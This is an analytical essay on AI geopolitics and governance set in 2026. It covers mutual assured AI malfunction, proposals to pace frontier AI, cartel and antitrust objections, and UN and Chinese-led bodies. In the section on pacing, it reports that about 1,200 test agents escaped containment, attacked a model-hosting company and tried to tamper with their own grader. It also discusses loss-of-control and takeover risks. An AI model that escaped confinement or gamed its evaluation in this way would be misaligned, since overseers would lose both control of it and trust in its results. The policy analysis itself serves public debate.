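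Sytsma and Moon also conclude that a well-informed inspector can still expose cheating shortly before AGI arrives, but that other countries then have little time left to punish it. They suggest making a country's position after AGI depend on its conduct beforehand. A cheater might lose its share of the benefits, for example. But nobody could take anything from a cheater that had become strong enough to ignore everyone else, so this threat is more likely to deter a country that expects to come first by a small margin than one that expects to dominate.

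### How people behave in simulated races

The models assume that governments calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster but added to their own risk. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players could not plan around a known final round. Players who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development.

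This supports the worry that a cautious leader may face a reckless rival that is behind. In the experiment, though, each player's gamble endangered only that player. A reckless government would put other countries at risk too, and might gamble more because it wouldn't suffer all the harm itself. But a government would also have advisers and far more to lose than someone in an experiment, which might make it more careful.

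Games played by experts are more realistic but harder to interpret. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, participants explore how AI might develop. The game was free-form role-play until mid-2019 and became more structured later. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) bases its lessons on a structured consultation with the game's three senior facilitators, so they reflect what three people noticed and remembered, with no comparison group. The game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may have influenced the scenarios and the players. It can suggest moves that governments should prepare for, but it is poor evidence of how often real rivals would cooperate.

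### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a way for rivals to restrain each other without first agreeing on a treaty. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals disable the project. Since each country expects this, none should try.

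They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause, and because nobody could verify it. They also reject an American project to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly. China could see such a project from space and wouldn't wait quietly for it to finish, since the Americans could either lose control of their AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate China.

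They also fear how much risk governments would accept in a race. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. A government afraid of losing to a rival might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of its AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible forms of sabotage as a ladder of escalation, starting with spying. Next, insiders or hackers might secretly corrupt training data so that the finished model performs badly, much as the Stuxnet program secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment. An open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply would be more serious. A government could go further and fire missiles at the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

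The name MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it had hurt anyone. A government would therefore have to decide whether to attack based on what it thought the project might become.

A state that threatens sabotage needs to see what its rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy now, because a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone could give access to most AI companies. An intelligence explosion might be harder to notice inside a data centre that also served ordinary customers. If research were moving at ten times its usual speed, a project that went unnoticed for six weeks would make more than a year's worth of normal progress. One proposed remedy is inspection by AI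 systems that report only whether a site is obeying the rules, so that inspectors don't learn commercial or military secrets.

The rivals also need to agree on what would justify an attack. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from attacking, mostly through retaliation, at 20 and the harm from being dominated at 100. It would do better to attack once it thought the chance of being dominated was above 20%. Two competent analysts could easily estimate that chance at 10% and 30% for the same project. Fully automated AI research is one possible red line, but a company might hand its research over to AI gradually, without any single step that looked like a bid for dominance.

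Reassurance may therefore be as important as threats. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States out of fear of its AI, even if that AI couldn't deliver dominance. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This would be difficult because a promise made before AGI might not bind a later president.

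Deterrence also fails if rivals can't carry out the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently protect data centres above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

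Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such fortifications. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, but the United States left it thirty years later. Their strategy also has some internal tension, because they want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, and many of the same precautions would keep out a foreign government's saboteurs.

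The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should explain their escalation ladders in advance, build data centres far from cities and develop better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They note that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage easier to hide and reduces the diplomatic damage. But if the victim doesn't know it was attacked, the sabotage can delay the project without deterring the next one. A government could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate, because training runs are so unpredictable.

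Two other RAND researchers disagree about how much states should rely on these threats, or at least emphasise different sides of the problem. In Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when the rivals play the game only once, which supports the claim that the incentives already exist. But Root also finds that pre-emptive strikes make the situation less stable and that shared dangers can lead to cooperation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. These approaches could be combined, but a country that had just sabotaged its rival would struggle to reassure it.

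*Against racing to AGI* also doubts that deterrence could stop AI permanently, but considers it promising, partly because each side would slow the other down. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly agree that deterrence is temporary, and don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want to use it to gain time and to give both sides a reason to allow inspection. If this goes well, MAIM may lead to an agreement of the kind it was supposed to make unnecessary.

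The plan that Hendrycks and colleagues call the "Multipolar Strategy" would concentrate power in a few countries. Any state able to disable a frontier AI project could veto it without persuading a council or a court. Most states lack that ability and would have no say. The plan would also keep advanced chips away from "rogue actors", including small pariah states, and the countries that control the chips would presumably decide who counted as one. The governments of the great powers could also use the fear of sabotage as an excuse to put AI companies under military protection and tell the public less about their work.

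The arrangement would at least be easier to undo than a world authority. It would create no permanent body, and a government that abused its veto would have to expect others to do the same.

### Whether a balance can last

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a July 2025 RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight scenarios for what the world might look like afterwards. geopolitic.ro (2025) reprinted RAND's summary of three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

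These scenarios suggest that centralised development favours a single winner and dispersed development favours competing blocs, but either could have the opposite result. If the United States and China both centralised, they might become two closely matched powers. If development were dispersed, one laboratory might start an intelligence explosion and leave the others unable to catch up. Dispersed development doesn't guarantee equality either, since China has a larger role in "Cold War 2" but most other countries don't.

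"The Corked Bottle" shows how rivals might move from racing to restraint. In its numerical example, based on RAND's earlier model, a frightening accident could raise the perceived cost of danger from 1 to 3, which would make a mutual halt stable. But this works only if the accident is bad enough to change governments' minds and mild enough for people to recover from, and nobody can plan on that.

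There are good reasons to doubt that one country will win outright. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no clear finish line and that competitors will copy what the leader builds. It points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But the Soviet Union caught up partly because the United States didn't use its monopoly to stop it. A country with a decisive strategic advantage in AI might be able to stop its rivals without a nuclear war, and would then have less reason to hold back.

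A balance of power seems fairly stable while progress is gradual enough for a rival that is behind to copy the leader, or disable its project, before the lead becomes overwhelming. A fast intelligence explosion would weaken these protections, because rivals would have less time to notice, copy or attack, and the prize for winning would be larger. Governments that want to avoid both a world authority and a single winner would be wise to start inspecting each other's projects while AGI still seems years away, because inspection will be much less useful once both sides think they are about to build it.

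## The 2026 plan to slow frontier AI: who would set the pace

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to deliberately slow gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would keep training models, and Amodei expects progress to still seem fast. The plan involves no world authority, but someone would have to decide how fast is too fast. Much of the argument since September has been about who that should be.

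Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July OpenAI had lost control of some of its own agents during a test of their hacking skills. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the plan, describes how about 1,200 agents escaped from a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio objects, in *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast. That is a fair complaint about the date, but the incident is still good evidence that agents can misbehave together in ways their developer didn't intend.

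### The three steps

Amodei wants every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight give the example of a model that can break into computer systems at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before developing it further. Companies could also restrict computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei would prefer regulation to a voluntary pact, because regulation would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

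The last step is agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. This limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei himself thinks governments are unlikely to agree on a global pause.

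Each step gives power to different people. Evaluators can report a problem but can't stop a training run. Companies or legislators would set the limits in democracies, and governments would negotiate the rest. Most of the world's people have no part in the first two steps and would take part in the third only if their governments were invited.

### From winning with AI to slowing it

Amodei used to want a lead in AI for a more ambitious purpose. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. The coalition would gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would be better off giving up the competition. He hoped this might give the democracies a lasting advantage, which he compared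 to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

By January 2026, Amodei was more worried about whether human institutions were mature enough to handle the power of AI (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that he also feared governments would use AI as a weapon and economic power would end up with a few people. He still wanted to restrict chip sales to China, but now his reason was to give democracies a "buffer" to build AI more carefully.

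The September essay still supports the lead, now for this newer reason. Amodei wants it to be "as large as possible" to give democracies breathing room, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. An Anthropic policy paper about AI in 2028 describes locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues against a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

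The change of purpose matters because a government that wants time for safety work will behave differently from one that wants its rivals to give in. But China can't see which purpose the United States has, since the same chip controls and the same lead would serve either plan, and a future American president could return to the earlier one. The New Indian Express adds that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips but only one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, so the data might do more for a joint slowdown than the chip controls.

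### What the companies did

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Within two days of Amodei's essay, the heads of three rival companies endorsed his idea, but they didn't all want the same thing. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and recirculated his own suggestion that competitors test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his plan for an industry-wide standards body.

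OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". Later that month the White House Accord committed six companies to monitoring and outside audits. But companies kept releasing new products. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a programmer, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the call to slow down.

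On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than earlier ones.

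Outsiders can't easily check any of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to resume. The delay is probably real, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale in October, and false statements to investors are illegal. But a delay that a company can start and end on its own does little to reassure its competitors.

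Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal on the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. As the main yardstick, they suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text made up of N pieces, or tokens, the formula is

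perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction.

Comparing companies this way is hard because their models may divide text into tokens differently. If two models give the same passage a total probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, one that divides it into 100 tokens gets a perplexity of 8, while one that divides it into 150 gets 4. Companies could solve this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

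Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure. On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but warned that the measure is easy to game. He also expected it to push developers towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

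This dispute is partly about power, because whoever chooses the measure influences which company reaches the limit first. Diario TI notes that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### How a safety limit can protect the leaders

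The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would enrich Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to restrain competition, usually by raising prices or producing less. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can benefit in a similar way, even if they all sincerely want to prevent a disaster.

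Suppose two leading companies have models that score 100 on an agreed scale, and a newcomer's model scores 70. A rule bars any company from gaining more than 10 points a year. The newcomer might have caught up in two years without the rule, but with it stays 30 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. The leaders can spend less on research without worrying that the newcomer will overtake them.

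A fixed ceiling would do the opposite, as would a speed limit that applied only to the most capable models. Under a ceiling of 120, the newcomer could catch up while the leaders waited, and all three would then have to compete on price. Whether pacing protects the leaders therefore depends a good deal on the form of the limit. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to a ceiling, though one that would rise over time.

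Compliance costs can also protect the leaders. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and Il Foglio argues that it explains why Anthropic accepts evaluators and then asks governments to require them of everyone. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 40% for one that takes in $500 million. A smaller developer would need fewer evaluators, but its costs probably wouldn't fall in proportion to its size.

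Cartels often collapse because members secretly cheat, for example by offering discounts. The American Conservative recalls that American railway companies lobbied for a rule requiring them to publish their rates, which made secret discounts easier to detect. Evaluators who check whether AI companies are keeping to an agreed pace would also make cheating easier to detect. Their inspections would make a cartel more stable for the same reason they would make a safety agreement trustworthy, so having honest inspectors doesn't answer the charge that the agreement is a cartel.

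Someone can support a rule in good faith and also profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for laws that suit both moral campaigners and people who profit from them. Bans on Sunday alcohol sales, for example, suited both Baptists and illegal sellers. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei is both a moral campaigner and someone who profits.

Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat a pact to slow capability gains as a restriction on output, which is illegal under American competition law, whatever its purpose, if the agreement does nothing else. A pact to share safety research, with each company setting its own schedule, would carry much less legal risk. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions, while Altman says companies can start without one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four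 consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of agreeing to slow down and quoting both men. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

The best reply is that Amodei mainly wants a law, and that the law could spare newcomers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. The American Conservative also suggests that unprofitable companies want a truce so they can cut spending. That may be true of OpenAI, whose losses have grown, but Anthropic has reported two profitable quarters and was ahead of its rivals when Amodei called for a slowdown.

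The cartel objection is strong against a private agreement on pace, because the companies would choose a limit that suited them without anyone else having a vote. It is weaker against a public law that exempts smaller developers. But a newcomer hoping to overtake Anthropic will probably have to spend more than $1 billion a year on research, which would bring it under the rules too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Legislators could guard against this by limiting only the most capable models and charging developers for evaluators in proportion to their revenue.

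### Whether companies can police themselves

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't be the one to set the pace. Amodei compared the evaluators to the officials regulators station inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those officials are there because the government requires it, and that the threat of heavy fines gives their findings weight. An evaluator invited by Anthropic has no such power.

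Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would depend on the AI industry if it paid them well, but that if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at the AI companies. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

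Amodei has since moved towards Karpf's position. In his November essay, he calls for independent testing and for regulators who can block a model's training, internal use or release when the risk is unacceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A voluntary scheme can be useful in the meantime, since legislators can learn from it what evaluators need before writing the rules.

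Experience so far supports some of Karpf's doubts. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could require that access. It would also give officials the power to stop a company's work, and a company would then need a published rule and a court to appeal to, as the secret standards behind the American interventions of June 2026 show.

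### Foreign control and American control

The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, objected that foreign officials could limit Americans' freedoms. The first two steps wouldn't give them that power, because American companies and American law would set the limits. An agreement with China might, since each side would probably want inspectors or monitoring devices in the other's data centres. The United States would have to consent first, and the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty can't override the rights in the Constitution. But the Constitution doesn't obviously protect a right to train a very large model, so Americans who wanted to train one would depend on their negotiators.

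The Global Times, a newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, made the opposite charge, that the plan serves American hegemony. The speed limit gives this some support, because if both countries may improve their models only at the same rate, a country that is a year behind stays a year behind. Chip controls would then make it harder for China to catch up even after the limit ended. In 1946 Gromyko objected to a similar sequence, in which the Soviet Union would have had to accept controls while the Americans still had the bomb.

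Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while seeking cooperation, which leaves Beijing with little to gain from opening its data centres to inspectors. His defenders can reply that China also benefits if American companies don't lose control of their AI, and that a leader who is well ahead has time to be careful. These are reasonable grounds for China to welcome an American slowdown, but not for it to accept permanent second place in return. The United States could instead offer to relax chip controls gradually as inspections succeeded.

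### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

The United States might be able to slow down without China's agreement. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, concluded in December 2026 that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones.

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. They also benefit from published research, from training data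 that becomes cheaper after a few months, and from theft.

If a limit on computing power made American developers give up half of theirs, the United States would lose a substantial part of its lead but stay ahead. Their 16-fold advantage, worth 13 months, is four doublings, or about three and a quarter months per doubling if each is worth the same amount of time. Halving their computing power would remove one doubling and reduce the 13 months to just under 10. If Chinese developers still recovered six and a half months by following, the actual lead would fall from six and a half months to a little over three. The effect of a ban on using AI for AI research is harder to assess, because developers would give up more if such research was about to become much faster.

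ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring developers to wait longer before releasing finished models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the real gap between them might not change much and could even widen. The rule wouldn't slow capability growth itself, since developers could keep improving their models in private.

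That option is the better of the two for keeping the American lead, but it could concentrate power more within the United States. During the extra six months, a few companies and whichever officials they worked with would have the most capable AI, while customers, independent researchers and foreign governments would not. Davidson and colleagues identify this kind of exclusive access as one of the main ways AI could help a small group seize power. To guard against this, a rule on release delays would need to give several outside bodies early access.

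The estimates depend on how well companies can stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99%. But it can't hide the edits Claude makes and the tests Claude runs from customers who use it to write software, and a rival can train on those. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. That is longer than the present lead, so a delay that long would still require American progress to continue more slowly or Chinese developers to slow down too.

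If ChinaTalk is right, American companies can't dismiss every proposed regulation by saying that China would win. One government could then slow frontier AI for everybody without a treaty. This would be quicker to arrange than a global regime, but the rest of the world would have no say in the pace.

### A citizens' assembly chosen by lot

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global citizens' assembly so that neither the companies nor the great powers set the pace alone. The assembly would be independent of both and reflect the diversity of humanity. Landemore and Tang reject the idea that slowing AI requires a worldwide regulator with the power to coerce everyone.

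They argue that the race is a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only from fear that someone else will. RAND's model of the race has this structure when the shared cost of danger is 3. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 1 + 5p from holding back and 3 + 2p from accelerating, so it should hold back if p is at least two thirds. Trustworthy information could raise p above that level without coercion.

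However, more trust makes no difference if governments consider the danger small, as in RAND's example with a cost of 1. The New Indian Express reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, so his government may not see the game the way Landemore and Tang do.

Landemore and Tang want to build the necessary trust through verification and a witness whom every side believes. Outside evaluators could provide some of the verification. But the companies hire them and define the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. An assembly could set the thresholds itself and judge the evaluators' findings in public.

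No register lists everyone on Earth, so a global assembly can't draw its members directly by lot. The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change, first drew places by lottery, weighted by population. Local organisations then recruited candidates near each place, and a second lottery picked the 100 members. An AI assembly of the same size would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. A lottery makes it hard to bribe or threaten members in advance, but governments could still put pressure on local recruiters, and on members once their names were known. The experts who briefed the members would also have considerable influence, because few people chosen at random can judge a safety test without help.

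Whether the assembly concentrated power would depend on how much authority it had. If it only published its judgements, it would concentrate very little, because anyone could ignore them. If it could order every developer to stop, it would become a single global authority, though an unusual one, since its members would serve only briefly and have no career to protect.

The assembly would have no police or inspectors, so someone else would have to carry out its decisions. Companies could promise to obey it, national legislatures could write its thresholds into law, or the countries that make advanced chips could refuse to supply developers that defied it. National citizens' assemblies have had mixed success in getting their proposals adopted. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens considered the country's abortion ban, and the government then held a referendum in 2018 in which voters repealed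 it. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered, but he rejected three, and parliament weakened others.

Both of those assemblies worked within a state that could turn their advice into law, but there is no world state. A global assembly would therefore depend most on the US and Chinese governments, which it was meant to reassure. The United States has rejected global rules for AI at the United Nations, and would have even less reason to accept orders from a body in which Americans held about 4% of the seats.

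## The United Nations, China's proposed organisation and the American refusal

By December 2026, governments had set up two bodies at the United Nations to study and discuss AI, and China had founded an organisation in Shanghai with 38 member countries. The United States refuses to accept the authority of these bodies, though so far none of them can give anyone orders. Whether they are a step towards a single system depends on their powers and on which countries have stayed out.

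### The panel and the dialogue at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue on AI in resolution 79/325 of August 26, 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, according to Trend's *OSN vytvorilo nový poradný orgán pre umelú inteligenciu*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States was one of the two countries voting against. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the panel's chairs.

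In the dialogue, governments and others compare policies and experience. They first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Iran put forward five proposals there, including a regional AI academy and a fund for start-up companies, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Iran could present these ideas at the meeting, but it had no vote that could bind anyone.

Neither body is a regulator. Within the UN, only the Security Council can impose obligations on every country. France organised a Council session on September 23 about malicious uses of AI and the danger of losing control of advanced models. According to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026), the expected speakers included Amodei, Altman, Bengio and the head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked. The United States or China could veto any action the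 Council proposed in response.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at its annual AI conference in 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement, and there are now 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, which together with China have about 2.5 billion people, or 30% of the world's population. The nine countries that would found MacAskill's proposed AGI project have 9%. No major Western democracy signed the WAICO agreement, The Rio Times reports in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*.

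WAICO's main functions are to align technical standards, help systems work together and encourage open-source software, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. It will deal only with civilian AI, according to a Kazakh government notice in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. China's foreign ministry wants it to focus on training and practical cooperation in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America (Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026)).

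China was the first member to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). A Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect on November 26.

None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a member, so it isn't a regulator either. It could still gain influence through standards, because if 38 countries buy systems that meet specifications drafted in Shanghai, foreign suppliers will want to meet them too. It would then matter a great deal whether the other members could outvote China, the host and by far the strongest AI developer among them.

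Guterres attended the launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". WAICO addresses part of that concern by giving a seat to many governments that have had little say elsewhere, but it does nothing about control by a handful of companies.

### Sovereignty, tyranny and competitive advantage

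Before the General Assembly met in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China declined to support them. On September 22 Trump told the Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control superintelligence, the word he now wants everyone to use for AI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated this to the Security Council the next day and said a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future.

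The two speeches mixed several objections that call for different answers, including one about sovereignty. Kratsios said that Americans' representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and advised other governments to do the same for their own people. A treaty that each legislature ratifies and writes into its own law would respect this principle. National rules alone may not be enough, though, because an AI that escapes in one country can attack computers in another. The principle should also protect foreigners, who were not represented when Washington cut off their access to two models in June.

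Kratsios also praised "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear", which is close to Thiel's argument that fear of catastrophe could lead to a world tyranny. Thiel's argument is a serious objection to a council that could close data centres anywhere. The United States also opposed the 40 scientists who write reports, although the argument has little force against them.

Trump's alternative also concentrates a good deal of power. Lagardien (2026), in *China can reel in the runaway world*, quotes a post in which Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post, Trump claimed tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His supporters can reply that Congress, courts and voters restrain a president, while a world authority might have nobody to restrain it. That is a good reason to prefer national control if those checks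 work, but courts can do little about a standard that the government keeps secret.

Trump's main objection concerns competitive advantage. He told the Assembly that the United States leads China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle the technology's growth. No voting rule or bill of rights would resolve this objection, because any effective limit would slow the leading country.

The wish to stay ahead can also be a reason to join. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that a country that sets standards helps its own companies sell abroad. If developing countries adopt Chinese rules, Chinese firms will find it easier to export their models, while American firms will face extra costs and political dilemmas. They admit that China's participation may be more performance than substance, but think it wins goodwill anyway. Their argument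 is convincing for ordinary product standards, where the United States gives up influence by staying away. It applies much less to limits on frontier training, which would disadvantage the leading country whoever drafted them.

### The two leading powers talk to each other

China is keener than the United States on building institutions, but it didn't back the September call for binding measures either. Its foreign ministry answered Trump's post by saying that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Both countries have also been tightening control over their own models. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting access to approved users, partly because it fears Americans would use them to attack Chinese networks.

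The two governments agreed to renew their dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi Jinping met earlier in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, want experts to run these talks as a technical exchange about hacking, biological and nuclear misuse, and unreliable software. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces risks, without making binding commitments. Export controls and access to American models would stay off the agenda so that those disputes don't disrupt the other discussions. This seems achievable, though Chinese officials may wonder why the talks exclude the restrictions that hurt them most.

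Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek version of an article for *Foreign Affairs*, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. But Trager notes that Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, and that in November Trump said he and Xi had agreed to introduce joint guardrails. If Trump meant it, he objected at the UN less to limits than to letting other countries help set them. An agreement between two governments would suit that preference, but the other 191 UN members would have to live with guardrails they hadn't discussed.

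### Six criteria for a central body

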